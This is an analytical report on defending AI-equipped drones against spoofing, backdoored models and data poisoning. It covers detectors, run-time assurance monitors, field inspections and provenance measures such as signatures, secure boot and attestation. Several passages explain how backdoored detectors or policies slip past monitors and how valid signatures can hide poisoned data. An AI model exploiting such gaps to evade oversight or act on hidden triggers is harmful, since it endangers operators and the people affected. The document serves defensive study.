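Software can look for false data by comparing sensors that measure related things in different ways. A common method, the chi-square test, takes the gap between the satellite reading and the filter's prediction, squares it, and scales it by the expected noise. Wang and colleagues set the alarm at 11.1, and normal readings should score below that 95 per cent of the time.

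The test caught two cruder attacks, which added an error to the satellite position or multiplied it by a constant. It missed SSD on all three paths. Of two detectors designed for robotic vehicles, one never raised an alarm. The other raised one only on the spiral path, 31 seconds into a 48-second flight, but in earlier work it had typically detected attacks in about 0.3 seconds.

Engineers can't fix this just by making the alarm more sensitive. At a 95 per cent threshold, one normal reading in twenty already sets it off, which means about three false alarms a minute at one satellite reading per second. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the filter's noise settings during flight instead. But the change they recommend looks mistaken, because by their own formula it would increase K and give the false readings more weight.

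Adding another sensor is more promising. Wang and colleagues cite research on self-driving cars in which adding lidar, a laser distance sensor, greatly weakened attacks that shifted the satellite-derived position by a constant amount. The combined system was still vulnerable during some periods.

The benefit of cross-checking sensors depends on how independent they are. If two checks each miss 10 per cent of attacks for unrelated reasons, both miss only 1 per cent, but if they miss the same attacks, the second check adds nothing. Two cameras whose images go to the same backdoored detector are not independent. Nor are a satellite receiver, a lidar and a camera that send their readings through one compromised computer, because code on that computer can alter the readings to make them agree.

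Some errors also involve things the other sensors don't measure. Lidar can confirm that there is a large object in a field, but it may not show whether the object is an army truck or an ambulance.

### Run-time assurance

Run-time assurance limits what a complicated controller can do, because engineers may not be able to verify the controller itself. A monitor checks the aircraft against fixed limits, such as a minimum height, a maximum speed or a boundary on the map. When the aircraft is about to cross one, a switch hands control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified, which might brake, climb or land. The standards organisation ASTM International sets out this arrangement for aircraft in its standard practice F3269. Because the monitor does not depend on the cause of the misbehaviour, it works equally well against a bug, an accidental training error and a backdoor.

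The switch has to happen early enough for the simple controller to succeed. A drone with speed v, braking deceleration a and reaction delay t needs a distance of

v × t + v² / (2a)

to stop. At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 4 metres per second squared, that is 17.5 metres. If a backdoored policy accelerated towards a boundary, the monitor would take over 17.5 metres short of it and the drone would stop in time. A similar rule based on a distance sensor could probably have stopped the robot in the Intersection experiment before it hit the other one.

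The calculation assumes that the monitor has the drone's correct position. With an error of 10.47 metres in the wrong direction, as at the end of the U-shaped path, the monitor would switch when the drone was only about 7 metres from the boundary, and the drone would end up some 10 metres beyond it. Designers can widen the safety margin, but this reduces the usable airspace on every ordinary flight. A monitor with its own source of position data would be better protected.

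The monitor, the switch and the simple controller also have to be where the attacker can't change them. In a design like *OpenFlyV2*, they could go on the separate flight controller that follows the model's waypoints. If the learned network runs on the flight controller itself, as in the PX4 neural network mode, malicious code that came with the network might be able to change the monitor too. And if the vendor's updates replace all the firmware on the flight controller, they also replace the monitor. An attacker could also use the safe response to keep the drone from finishing its mission, with a trigger that repeatedly pushes it towards a limit so that it lands or returns home every time.

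Run-time assurance protects least against a bad decision that the aircraft carries out safely. Suppose a backdoor makes a drone follow a different vehicle from the one it was ordered to follow. The drone may stay at the permitted height and speed, inside its boundary and clear of every obstacle, so the monitor would not switch to the backup controller. To catch the mistake, the monitor would need its own way to recognise the right vehicle. That probably means a second trained model, and the buyer would also have to ask where that model's weights and training data came from.

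## What inspections of drones in service have found

In 2026, inspectors found an undeclared connection to China on British military boats. Two other public examples concern aircraft. One is an audit of two DJI drones, and the other involves an Indian military laboratory. In each case, the inspectors looked mainly for data leaks, hidden code or foreign parts.

### Cameras on the Royal Navy's boats

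In March 2026, the British company Kraken Technology Group won a £12.3 million contract to supply the Royal Navy with 20 uncrewed K3 Scout boats, according to the Navy's *Navy to buy 20 uncrewed boats as testbeds for future operations* (2026). The boats are for the Coastal Forces Squadron and the Royal Marines' 47 Commando. In August, the Telegraph, citing an unnamed defence source, reported that Chinese-made components in the boats' cameras had been sending data to China.

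The Ministry of Defence confirmed part of this to the defence news outlet TWZ. In *Chinese Components In Royal Navy's New Drone Boat Raise Cyber Security Concerns*, a spokesperson says that a routine cyber vulnerability assessment identified "an issue" with a subsystem of the boats. An investigation then found "no evidence of MOD data or systems being accessed, compromised or transmitted externally". Singsit (2026), in *UK MoD plays down leak fears over China-linked K3 USV cameras*, also reports that the ministry found no evidence of a security compromise.

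The signals were "heartbeats", short automatic messages that confirm a device is switched on and working. *UK steps up scrutiny of defense supply chain after China scare* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by ThePrint, goes further than the ministry's statement. It reports that defence officials confirmed the messages went to an internet address in China and could show where the boats were and whether they were in use.

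That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no ministry data left the boats, though TWZ suggests the ministry may not count heartbeats as its data. A partner at the consultancy Avella Security, writing in TechRadar's *Made in China, flying for Britain*, sees no public evidence that the signals exposed the navy's locations or movements, but notes that such messages can reveal when a device comes online and how long it stays on, which someone could combine with other intelligence.

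Alicia Kearns, the opposition's security spokeswoman, went well beyond these findings. She said that the cameras had been recording the faces, training and operations of special forces, and that data was flowing back to Chinese addresses. A heartbeat signal does not need to contain pictures, and neither the ministry nor Kraken has confirmed that any left the boats.

The navy responded by cutting the cameras off from the internet, according to LBC's *Spy cameras on Navy drones used by UK's elite special forces*. Kraken said that it and the navy had carried out a full audit and closed any potential vulnerabilities. It is unclear how long the cameras had been sending signals. LBC reports that the Royal Marines had used the fleet since March, but on 11 March the navy was still saying it was "set" to buy it.

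The public accounts do not identify the camera model or its supplier, though TWZ reports a rumour that the supplier is Canadian. They also do not explain why the component contacted China. Many internet-connected cameras routinely connect to their manufacturer's servers, so the signals alone do not establish that anyone meant to spy. The accounts also do not say whether the address in China could send commands back, or whether anyone analysed the camera's firmware to find out. They do not mention an AI model in the cameras or a test of one.

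The case is good evidence of how far a buyer can trust a supplier's word. The camera supplier had given assurances about security, and Kraken described the cameras as compliant with the US law that excludes certain Chinese manufacturers from defence equipment. Eight months earlier, Pollard (2025), a defence minister, had told Parliament in a written answer, *Unmanned Air Systems*, that the ministry did not operate Chinese-manufactured drones and regularly reviewed its supply chains. His answer may have been accurate, because a British boat whose cameras contain Chinese parts is not a Chinese-manufactured drone.

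The ministry found the signals by testing the equipment. It then began checking whether other contractors used the same camera supplier, but by mid-August it had decided not to audit the whole industry. Some officials told Bloomberg that the UK may have been lucky to find the problem.

### The OnDefend audit of two DJI drones

DJI commissioned OnDefend, a US cybersecurity company, to examine two of its current drones. *DJI Security Assessment* (2026) covers the Air 3S, a consumer model, and the Matrice 4E, a model for businesses, along with their controllers and apps. The examination ran from October 2025 to March 2026.

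OnDefend reported no critical, high or medium-risk findings. It listed ten low-risk weaknesses and thirteen observations, its term for behaviour that is not a vulnerability. The weaknesses included outdated encryption settings and login tokens that stayed valid too long. The team also found a default Wi-Fi password shared between devices, which DJI fixed with a firmware update.

The tests covered several routes for spying or tampering. The limits in the last column below are inferred from how each test works, not taken from OnDefend.

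| What OnDefend examined | What it reported | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic from the controllers | All connections went to US addresses, some of them on infrastructure associated with Alibaba and Tencent | A server in the United States that forwards data abroad |
| Radio emissions from 1 MHz to 6 GHz | Every emission came from a known function | A transmitter that stayed silent during the tests or used a higher frequency |
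| Circuit boards and their components | No tampering or unauthorised changes | A function built into the expected chips of every drone |
| The two flight apps | Low-risk flaws, none a realistic danger to flight | A change introduced in a later version |
| Attempts to break into the controllers or modify their firmware | The controllers resisted | A hidden function in DJI's own approved firmware |

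In the radio tests, OnDefend first recorded the background signals with the drones switched off, then looked for new signals when they were switched on, paired and flying. It removed parts one at a time and used a one-millimetre antenna to trace signals to individual chips. Some frequencies were missing from DJI's filings with US regulators, but they changed in step with the drone's documented control link, and OnDefend concluded that they were by-products of the circuits that generate it. It still advised DJI to remove antenna parts meant for an optional mobile-network adapter from drones sold in the United States.

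DJI's Local Data Mode kept the flight app from sending user data over the internet, as intended, but the controller's operating system and other apps could still connect. OnDefend advises operators who want complete isolation to turn off the controller's network connection as well.

### What the audit leaves open

The published report describes no test of AI models, weights or training data. AI appears only as OnDefend's own tool for comparing images of circuit boards. Testing a vision model would involve showing it pictures and checking its answers, and the published methods include nothing like this. If either drone used a model that had learned to overlook one kind of vehicle, it could pass every test in the table.

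The examination of ordinary code also had limits. OnDefend describes using software to translate the compiled apps into a more readable form, and watching the apps as they ran. For firmware, it describes recording the installed versions and trying to modify the controllers, but not a similar analysis of the code that flies the aircraft. The 16 published pages leave out a section of technical details that they refer to, so OnDefend may have done more than they describe.

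OnDefend tested two drones of each model. If someone had tampered with one in ten drones of a model, there would be an 81 per cent chance that two chosen at random were both untouched. If one in a hundred were affected, OnDefend would have needed to test 299 to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The small sample matters if someone tampered only with selected shipments. If DJI put the same function in every drone, two would be enough, provided that the tests could detect it.

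DJI commissioned the audit, which raises doubts about its independence. OnDefend bought the consumer drones without telling DJI and took the business drones from a dealer's stock. This made it harder for DJI to prepare special units for the test. But DJI authorised the rules of engagement and, according to the drone news site DroneXL (2026), disclosed that it had paid for the work. DJI is using the results in its appeal against US restrictions on its products.

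DJI (2026) acknowledges that the findings apply only to the software, firmware and hardware versions that OnDefend tested. OnDefend recommends repeating the tests for every major firmware release and every change of component or supplier, with samples large enough to be statistically meaningful. Its detailed findings refer to "no clear evidence of hidden backdoors", which DroneXL shortens to the slightly less cautious "No backdoors."

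### Earlier audits of DJI products

DJI has pointed to favourable audits for years. DroneXL lists examinations by Kivu Consulting, Booz Allen Hamilton, FTI Consulting, Germany's TÜV SÜD and the Idaho National Laboratory, the last at the direction of the US Department of Homeland Security. According to DroneXL, none found malware, a backdoor or data going abroad. DJI told the Dutch investigative platform Investico that Booz Allen examined three products, including special government editions of the Mavic Pro and Matrice 600 Pro.

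Both lists come from sources sympathetic to DJI and may not include all the research on its software, since a company has little reason to publicise an audit that went badly. The government editions may also differ from the drones sold to ordinary customers, and results for those older models are weak evidence about a drone released several years later.

Inspection results can differ from one product to the next. DroneXL reports that in 2024 FTI tested the Mavic 3T with the RC Pro controller and found no outbound traffic in Local Data Mode. OnDefend did find such traffic from both of the newer controllers it tested, although it did not find user data leaving the flight apps. The results don't contradict each other, because the equipment was different, but a buyer would have been wrong to assume from the 2024 result that the newer controllers also sent no traffic in that mode.

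The audits are still evidence against some of the broader accusations, such as the claim that every DJI drone constantly sends its pictures straight to China. A competent team recording the network traffic would very likely have noticed that. The audits are much weaker evidence against a function activated only by a particular date, place or command, because inspectors may never create that condition.

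### India's firmware laboratory

The Indian Army has set up a laboratory meant to look for dormant functions of this kind. Its name, AASHVAST, stands for Assessment and Analysis of Electronic Systems Hardware for Vulnerabilities and Security Threats. The army's chief opened it in New Delhi on 14 August 2026. Until then, the army had not checked the firmware of the drones it bought. The Indian Express' *6 high tech Army labs to to weed out foreign bugs* (2026) reports that the army plans at least five more laboratories and that inspection will be mandatory for all its drones.

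Technicians can read the software directly from a flight controller or camera, or load a stored copy. According to The Tribune's *Army sets up lab to detect Chinese components in drones*, the system then searches for hidden passwords, embedded keys and remote-access tools. It also checks whether the drone accepts only updates approved by its manufacturer and how its location controls behave when someone jams or fakes satellite signals. The system works offline and changes nothing on the drone.

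It covers about 14 types of vulnerability, according to The Indian Express, including code that makes a drone malfunction only at certain times or over certain places. Such code is the software equivalent of a backdoor trigger in an AI model, and an inspector could find it by reading the code, without flying the drone to the right place. An inspector who finds an instruction that compares the drone's position with a stored list of coordinates, for example, can ask what the list is for.

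These accounts describe what the laboratory is supposed to do. Much of the detail comes from Rajib Roy, a director of QuickPay, which developed the software and has a commercial interest in its reputation. Neither newspaper reports how many drones the laboratory has inspected, what it found, or how often its software misses a known flaw or raises a false alarm. An independent team could measure these error rates by planting harmless test functions in several firmware files and asking the laboratory to find them.

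Neither account mentions AI models. If the firmware contained a file of model weights, a scan for passwords and suspicious commands would not flag it, because the file would be a block of numbers.

The laboratory could have many drones to inspect. Outlook India's *Chinese Drones In India* (2026) reports that an industry body, Drone Federation India, counted 689 government tenders since 2021 that specified Chinese drones or components. Army units issued 580 of them, or 84 per cent. If accurate, the count suggests that the army's own buyers were asking for Chinese products, although India has barred domestic makers of military drones from using Chinese parts. However, the federation has an interest in promoting Indian drones, and the tenders don't show what the units received or whether anyone had tampered with it.

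### China's warning about foreign intrusion

Chinese officials have similar fears about foreign interference. In August 2026, the Ministry of State Security warned that foreign spy agencies were targeting drones controlled over mobile networks. In one case reported by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, intruders using several overseas internet addresses got past the login checks on an online platform that a large Chinese company used to manage inspection drones. They viewed inspection records, flight logs and equipment lists. The ministry says it helped the company block them.

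The ministry names neither the company nor the agency it suspects and offers no evidence that outsiders could check. An overseas address does not show who is using it, just as the Chinese address in the K3 case does not show who was receiving the signals.

Even if the account is accurate, it describes a break-in through ordinary security weaknesses. The ministry found unpatched software and weak passwords on the compromised platforms, and warned that such weaknesses could let an attacker send flight commands. It also warned that foreign agencies could plant malicious code through the supply chain and use drones to collect data covertly. Global Times reports no case of this happening, and the warning does not mention poisoned training data.

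### Whether the threat is rare or inspectors are missing it

None of these inspections or official warnings reports a poisoned dataset or a model backdoor in a drone in service. The American, British and Chinese claims discussed so far concern data leaks, remote control and ordinary malicious code. This may be because such attacks are rare, or because people are not looking in a way that would reveal them.

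There are good reasons to think hidden backdoors are rare. An attacker who wants flight logs can exploit a weak password, and a vendor that wants to ground drones can send an update, as Autel reportedly did. Both methods are simpler than training a model to respond to a hidden trigger, and their effects are easier to predict. The experiments with physical triggers also show how much distance and viewing angle can weaken a backdoor. A manufacturer that planted one would risk losing its foreign customers for an uncertain benefit.

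A model backdoor has advantages for some attackers. It works without a connection, and operators would probably mistake its effects for ordinary errors. An attacker saving the trigger for a war would not have used it yet, so there would be no incident to investigate. Governments may also keep their findings secret. DroneXL reports that the US defence department cited classified intelligence when it opposed DJI's appeal, and the public cannot tell what that intelligence covers.

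How much a clean inspection should reassure a buyer depends on its chance of finding a backdoor that is really there. Call that chance s, and let p be the probability the buyer gave to a backdoor beforehand. If the inspection finds nothing and never raises false alarms, the remaining probability is

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

Suppose the buyer initially puts the probability of a backdoor at 5 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration. If an inspection that would catch nine backdoors in ten finds nothing, the probability falls to about 0.5 per cent. If the inspection would catch only half, it falls to about 2.6 per cent. An inspection that never examines the model would catch almost none, so the probability stays at about 5 per cent.

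For model backdoors, the inspections described here are close to that last case, since none of the public accounts describes a test of a model. For hidden transmissions, s is much higher, so OnDefend's audit can offer real reassurance about them even though it reveals almost nothing about model backdoors.

This favours the second explanation for why inspectors have reported nothing. But an inspection that cannot detect backdoors provides no evidence about whether the attacks are common or rare. For now, the case that they are rare has to rest on what attackers would gain and how difficult the attack is.

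In the K3 case, a monitor could catch the signals because they had to cross a network, and the ministry could then ask which other contractors used the same camera supplier. A detector that has learned to ignore something sends no such signal. If someone discovered that a public dataset was poisoned, an armed force could identify which of its drones might be affected only if it had a record of which models had been trained on that dataset.

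## Provenance records and digital signatures

Suppliers can record where a model and its data came from, and add cryptographic checks, at each stage from data collection to deployment on the drone. Most of these measures come from ordinary software security, where they are good at detecting when someone has changed a file on its way to the user. They help much less if the file was already harmful when its maker recorded it.

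### Hashes and records of training data

Publishing hashes, as the maintainers of LAION-400M did, lets a developer check that a downloaded dataset is the one the publisher released. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one pixel of one image changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

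The developer should get the published hash from somewhere other than the server that holds the data. Otherwise, an attacker who took over the account hosting a copy of VisDrone could replace both the archive and its hash. A digital signature prevents this. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the altered archive.

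NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), an information sheet written with CISA, the FBI and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises developers to sign the original data and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. If a developer permanently crops or resizes an image, the new version should go into the database as a separate entry with the change documented. This would matter for VisDrone, because the files that Ultralytics' script produces no longer match a hash of the original archive. An integrator would need to hash both versions and keep a copy of the script.

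The sheet also recommends an append-only ledger of changes to the data. A common way to build one is to include the previous entry's hash in each new hash:

hₖ = H( entryₖ, hₖ₋₁ )

If someone later edits entry 3, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. According to the NSA, a signed ledger helps ensure that no single party can manipulate the data undetected. But a company that controls the whole ledger and its signing key could recalculate the entire chain, so the simple chain above provides this protection only if someone outside the company has kept a recent hash.

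The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) warns, in allied guidance that it led and New Zealand's NCSC also published, that a hash shows only whether data matches what its source published, so it can't reveal changes made before publication. Wikipedia, for example, publishes copies of its text twice a month at known times, and a copy containing false edits would still match its hash. NSA's sheet cites an analysis that found attackers could poison as much as 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia by making such edits just before a copy is taken, too late for other editors to correct them.

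### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials typically lists each package in a product, along with its name, version and supplier, and the other packages it depends on. CycloneDX and SPDX are the two main formats. A program usually generates the list by scanning the software, but a developer can also write it by hand.

CNA, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, built a tool called VISTA to do this for drones, which Sugg describes in *Inside the Drone Software Supply Chain*. An open-source scanner called Syft lists the packages in a file system or a container image (software packaged with everything it needs to run). Another program, Grype, compares the list with known vulnerabilities and adds any matches, producing a bill of materials in CycloneDX format. VISTA loads this into a graph database, where the user can see which products share a package. In CNA's example,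 the same vulnerable package appeared in development kits for two unrelated flight controllers. An operator who flew both might have assumed that a flaw in one could not affect the other.

Drone makers rarely produce such lists, and Sugg gives several reasons. The industry is split between recreational, commercial and government aircraft, whose software varies widely in maturity, and smaller manufacturers follow few common standards. US agencies have published advice but no binding requirement, so Sugg expects most companies to do the minimum. The output of existing tools is hard to interpret, and small companies often lack the money and staff to produce bills of materials at scale. CNA has an interest in this argument because it designed VISTA to overcome these obstacles. But the reasons are plausible, and they fit what the Naval Postgraduate School students found when they asked drone companies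 for parts lists.

Sugg overstates what bills of materials can do by claiming that they ensure only trusted and verified software goes into a drone. VISTA found a known flaw in a recognisable package, but it would not find a software backdoor that nobody had reported.

PX4 version 1.18, in beta testing in August 2026, automatically generates an SPDX list of the source code behind every firmware build unless the developer turns the feature off. A manufacturer that builds on PX4 therefore gets a bill of materials for its flight controller with almost no extra work. The list does not cover the companion computer, where the detector usually runs.

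Newer versions of both formats have fields for models and datasets, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to require an AI bill of materials or equivalent documentation. But a scanner cannot fill in the training data by itself, because a weights file does not identify the images used to train the model. The supplier has to record them, and a company that fine-tuned the YOLO26 aerial weights on its own photographs might unknowingly leave out DOTA.

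An incomplete bill of materials still has some value. When the Ministry of Defence found that the K3 boats' cameras were contacting China, it had to find out which other contractors used the same supplier. With good bills of materials, it could have searched them for the supplier's name.

### Signed records of training

A build record lists the inputs to a program, the build instructions and the hash of the result. Under SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework, the service that builds the software produces this record and, at the stricter levels, also signs it. A developer who slips in extra code then can't easily falsify the record unless they also control the service.

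The same method can cover the training of a model. The record would hold hashes of the dataset, starting weights, training code and finished weights. It would include the training code because attacks such as BadDet+ depend on changing it. A valid record proves that a particular service produced the weights from the listed inputs, but someone still has to read the code and examine the data to check for backdoors and poisoning.

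With ordinary code, a buyer can go further and repeat the build. *Security*, a page from ArduPilot, the other major open-source autopilot project, suggests that users compile the firmware themselves if they want to be sure it matches the code they reviewed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre proposes a similar check for models, in which users build the model from components and instructions that the developer releases, then compare its checksum.

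This is harder with trained weights. Graphics processors add up long lists of rounded numbers, often in an order that varies from run to run, and with rounded numbers (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). These differences grow over thousands of training steps, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights, and therefore different hashes, even if nobody has tampered with either run. Developers can force a fixed order, which usually slows training somewhat, but anyone checking the result may still need the same hardware and software versions.

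### Signed models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), the industry group behind SLSA, released a tool for signing models in 2025. It calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. The recipient recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. The list can include the file of class names as well as the weights. Signing the class names is useful because swapping two of them could make a detector report every truck as a car without any change to the weights.

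A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files, so the recipient has to know whose key to expect. An attacker who uploads a backdoored detector to a public hub can sign it, and the check will pass because the attacker did publish it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved, so that engineers do not have to decide at every download whether to trust the signer.

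### Signed firmware and secure boot

A drone can check a signature when it receives an update and again each time it starts. The second check, called secure boot, also catches changes made after installation.

According to PX4's *Bootloader Secure Boot*, the manufacturer puts a public key into the bootloader, the small program that starts first, and signs each firmware image with the matching private key. At start-up, the bootloader checks the signature. If the check fails, it waits for a new upload and does not start the flight software. A valid signature proves that a holder of the private key approved this firmware and that nobody has changed it since.

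PX4 offers firmware signature checking as an option for manufacturers, but includes examples for only a few boards. The rescue drone's Pixhawk 6C is not one of them, so its builders would have had to adapt an example. The examples use a test key pair whose private key is published in PX4's source code. If a manufacturer forgot to replace the test keys, anyone could sign firmware that the drone would accept.

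Upload messages can also be misleading. In PX4's development version, some boards store firmware on a memory card and can skip the signature check at upload, but the tool still reports that the signature passed. The bootloader checks the firmware before running it, so the drone stays protected, but a log of successful uploads is not evidence that the images were verified.

ArduPilot's *Creating Tamperproof Firmware* describes a similar option. The manufacturer can normally store two keys of its own, and ArduPilot also holds a private key that lets a selected senior developer rescue a partner's drone in an emergency. A buyer therefore has to trust the people who hold that key as well as the manufacturer. In the user forum thread *Understanding the expected behaviour after secure firmware*, someone who had signed a flight controller's software found that the controller would not start ArduPilot's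 ordinary firmware, and another user confirmed that this was expected.

These signatures cover the flight controller's firmware but not necessarily everything that affects the flight. ArduPilot can run small add-on programs, written in Lua, from a memory card. The ArduPilot project recommends building these programs into the firmware, which would bring them under its signature.

Secure boot on the flight controller usually doesn't cover the AI model either. On the rescue drone, the detector's weights are on the Raspberry Pi, and secure boot on the Pixhawk would not detect it if someone replaced them. The integrator would need a second chain of checks on the companion computer, from its bootloader through its operating system to the weights file. Checking is simpler for a network that runs on the flight controller, an option PX4 has supported experimentally since version 1.17. If the manufacturer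 compiles the network into the firmware, one signature covers both.

### Remote attestation

Secure boot has the drone check its own software, while remote attestation lets an operator check remotely what the drone is running. As each program loads, the drone hashes it and stores the result in a protected chip. The operator's server then sends a random number, and the chip signs this number together with the stored hashes, using a private key that should never leave the chip. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The server compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

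Passing attestation proves that the drone loaded approved software when it started. If the start-up software also hashes the weights file, the operator can confirm that every aircraft in a fleet has the same model. Attestation would not normally reveal an attacker who took over a program after it had loaded. The list of approved hashes usually comes from the manufacturer, so a backdoored release from the manufacturer would still pass.

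The PX4 and ArduPilot pages on secure boot describe only how the drone checks itself, so an integrator that wanted attestation would probably have to add it.

### Authenticated command links

Even if a drone starts with approved software, someone may be able to send it false commands. Many drones communicate with their ground stations through MAVLink, a message format used by both PX4 and ArduPilot. Version 1.0 had no way to authenticate messages, a vulnerability recorded as CVE-2020-10282. According to Sugg, this allowed attackers to inject commands or pose as the ground station.

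MAVLink 2 added message signing, which version 1 does not support, according to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*. The ground station and the drone share a 32-byte secret key. The sender uses the key to calculate a short code from the message and a timestamp, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the codes match, somebody with the key sent the message and nobody has altered it. The content is not encrypted, so an eavesdropper can still read it.

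A drone that supports signing may not use it. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* explains that signing stays off, and the drone accepts every message, until someone installs a key. PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* warns that anyone who can reach an unsecured link can upload missions, start or stop the motors, or crash the drone. PX4 says that the open default is intentional, for development and testing, and that the integrator is responsible for securing the link.

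In March 2026, this default received its own vulnerability record. NIST's *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function. *CVE-2026-1579* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 on one common scale and 9.3 on a newer one. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026) warns that an attacker with access to the link could run any command on the flight controller's operating system, and lists emergency services and the defence industry among the affected sectors.

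The newer record shows that a bill of materials may not reveal whether a drone authenticates its messages. Such a list can identify software that supports only MAVLink 1, and Sugg argues that it would have shown which ground stations contained the vulnerable MAVLink library. But a drone with MAVLink 2 and no key is also unauthenticated, and its bill of materials could be identical to that of a drone with signing switched on.

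PX4 and ArduPilot also apply signing differently. MAVLink's specification lets each developer decide on some exceptions and suggests that a local USB cable could count as a secure connection. According to ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing*, USB is exempt, so anyone who can plug in a cable can change the key or turn signing off, unless the owner has disabled MAVLink on that port. PX4 requires signatures on USB too, but stores the key on a memory card, and removing the card disables signing. According to PX4, experts audited the signing protocol when its designers drafted it, but nobody has audited PX4's implementation.

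For a drone with untrusted parts, the shared key is a bigger problem. Every device that communicates through PX4 needs the key, possibly including the companion computer and the camera, and any of them can then sign commands as if it were the ground station. PX4 advises installing the key only on trusted devices. An integrator who installs it on a sealed camera module may give that module's maker a way to command the aircraft.

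### Following one model from supplier to drone

Suppose a detector passes through four companies before it reaches the drone. The data supplier publishes images with a signed hash. The trainer checks the hash, trains the detector and signs the weights, while its training service signs a record of the inputs and the result. The converter checks the trainer's signature, adapts the weights to the drone's chip and signs the new file. The integrator checks the converter's signature and repeats the conversion from the trainer's signed weights to see whether the results match. It then signs an update, and the drone checks that signature at installation and at every start.

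The table assumes that everyone carries out these checks, that an auditor compares the training record with the published hash and the delivered weights, and that nobody has stolen a key.

| Tampering | Dataset hash | Training record | Trainer's or converter's signature | Repeated conversion | Integrator's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier poisons images before signing the hash | No | No | No | No | No |
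| Someone alters a hosted copy of the images | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| An employee of the trainer adds images after the hash check | No | Yes, if the service recorded every input | No | No | No |
| Someone swaps the weights on their way to the converter | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Corrupted conversion software changes the model | No | No | No | Yes, if the integrator's copy is clean | No |
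| Someone swaps the converted model on its way to the integrator | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| An employee of the integrator swaps the model before signing | No | No | No | No | No |
| Someone alters the update on its way to the drone | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Someone replaces the weights on the drone | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the check covers the weights |

If the supplier poisons the training images before the first signature, every later signature check will still pass. The signatures correctly confirm that the trainer used the published images, that the converter used the resulting weights, and that the drone is running the approved model. A buyer who sees four genuine signatures may therefore trust the model more than they should.

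Signatures work best between companies, because the recipient can compare a file with what the sender signed. They offer less protection against tampering inside a company just before it signs. The buyer could detect tampering by a dishonest employee at the integrator by getting the hash of the approved model directly from the converter and comparing it with the file on the drone.

Conversion breaks the chain of signatures because the trainer's signature is not valid for the converted file, and the converter's signature proves only that the converter approved it. Repeating the conversion can link the converted file back to the trainer's original if both runs produce identical files, which normally requires the same software version, settings and sample images. However, if both companies downloaded the same corrupted package, their files would match even though both were wrong.

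### What valid records can conceal

Many of these records are self-reported. A signature on an AI bill of materials proves who made the claims in it, but the claims may be incomplete or false. Official guidance partly relies on such claims. NSA's sheet says buyers should strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify their systems free from known compromised data. A supplier that had never checked for poisoned data could truthfully certify this. The sheet also says it is currently impractical to prescribe exact methods for filtering the training data of large general-purpose models, and calls the work "a best-effort endeavor".

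Signing an old dataset does not reveal whether it was changed before it was signed. If the Tianjin team signed the VisDrone files today, the signature would not show whether a label had changed in 2019. Several versions are in circulation, so there may be no complete history to recover. An integrator can still hash the copy it uses now to detect any later change.

Someone who steals a private signing key can make a false file look genuine. Companies can reduce this risk by keeping private keys in dedicated hardware and requiring two people to approve each signature, but they also need a way to replace a key after a theft. Under PX4's instructions, the manufacturer changes the trusted key by installing a new bootloader through a debugging connector, which would be slow for a fleet already in customers' hands. PX4's signatures use ed25519, a method that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer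 could break. NSA recommends quantum-resistant signatures for AI data, and the same concern applies to firmware that may stay in service for many years.

None of these checks is designed to stop an attack by the supplier itself. Autel's no-fly update, if it worked as reported, came from the company entitled to issue it. Sherman recommends a "know your supplier" approach alongside tests of how the network behaves. Knowing the supplier helps a buyer decide whom to trust, but it does not show whether a trusted supplier has tampered with the network.

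### Where official guidance fits drones poorly

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the NSA sheet. The sheet gives drone builders sound advice on hashes, signatures and ledgers, but two of its other suggestions could mislead them.

It recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, provided those are few. This may help against general damage, but later experiments by Souly and colleagues cast doubt on whether it works against a backdoor.

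The sheet also gives a rule for telling an attack from the gradual loss of accuracy that occurs when conditions change. Slow changes probably mean that conditions have shifted, while abrupt ones more likely mean that someone is trying to compromise the model. A model backdoored before delivery might show neither pattern, because its average accuracy would stay the same from the first flight.

### Proving which data trained a model

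Ideally, a buyer would not have to take the supplier's word for the training data. Computer scientists have proposed several kinds of proof, such as "proof of learning" and "proof of training data". In a typical design, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and commits to the order in which the images will appear. A verifier later repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks that the results are close to the weights the trainer saved.

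Repeating only part of the training saves time but can miss a small amount of cheating. Suppose training is divided into 1,000 intervals and the verifier repeats 20 chosen at random. If the trainer used undeclared images in 100 intervals, the verifier has about an 88 per cent chance of repeating at least one of them. The chance falls to 2 per cent if the trainer used such images in only one interval. The verifier must also allow for small rounding differences between honest runs, and researchers have shown that a dishonest trainer can exploit this tolerance to forge some of the early proofs.

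Other designs avoid repeating the work. A trainer can run the training inside a protected processor that signs a statement about the code and data it used, much as in remote attestation, but the buyer then has to trust the processor's maker. A zero-knowledge proof lets the trainer prove that it did the calculation correctly without revealing the data, but producing one for a whole training run takes far more computing than the training itself. Statistical tests can estimate whether a particular image was in the training set, but they need the image to start with, so they can't identify unknown ones.

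An integrator that can obtain the images and training code for a small drone detector may find it simpler to train the detector in-house, because fine-tuning a model with a few million weights takes little compute. The integrator then knows which data went into that stage, though it still depends on someone else's record for the starting weights.

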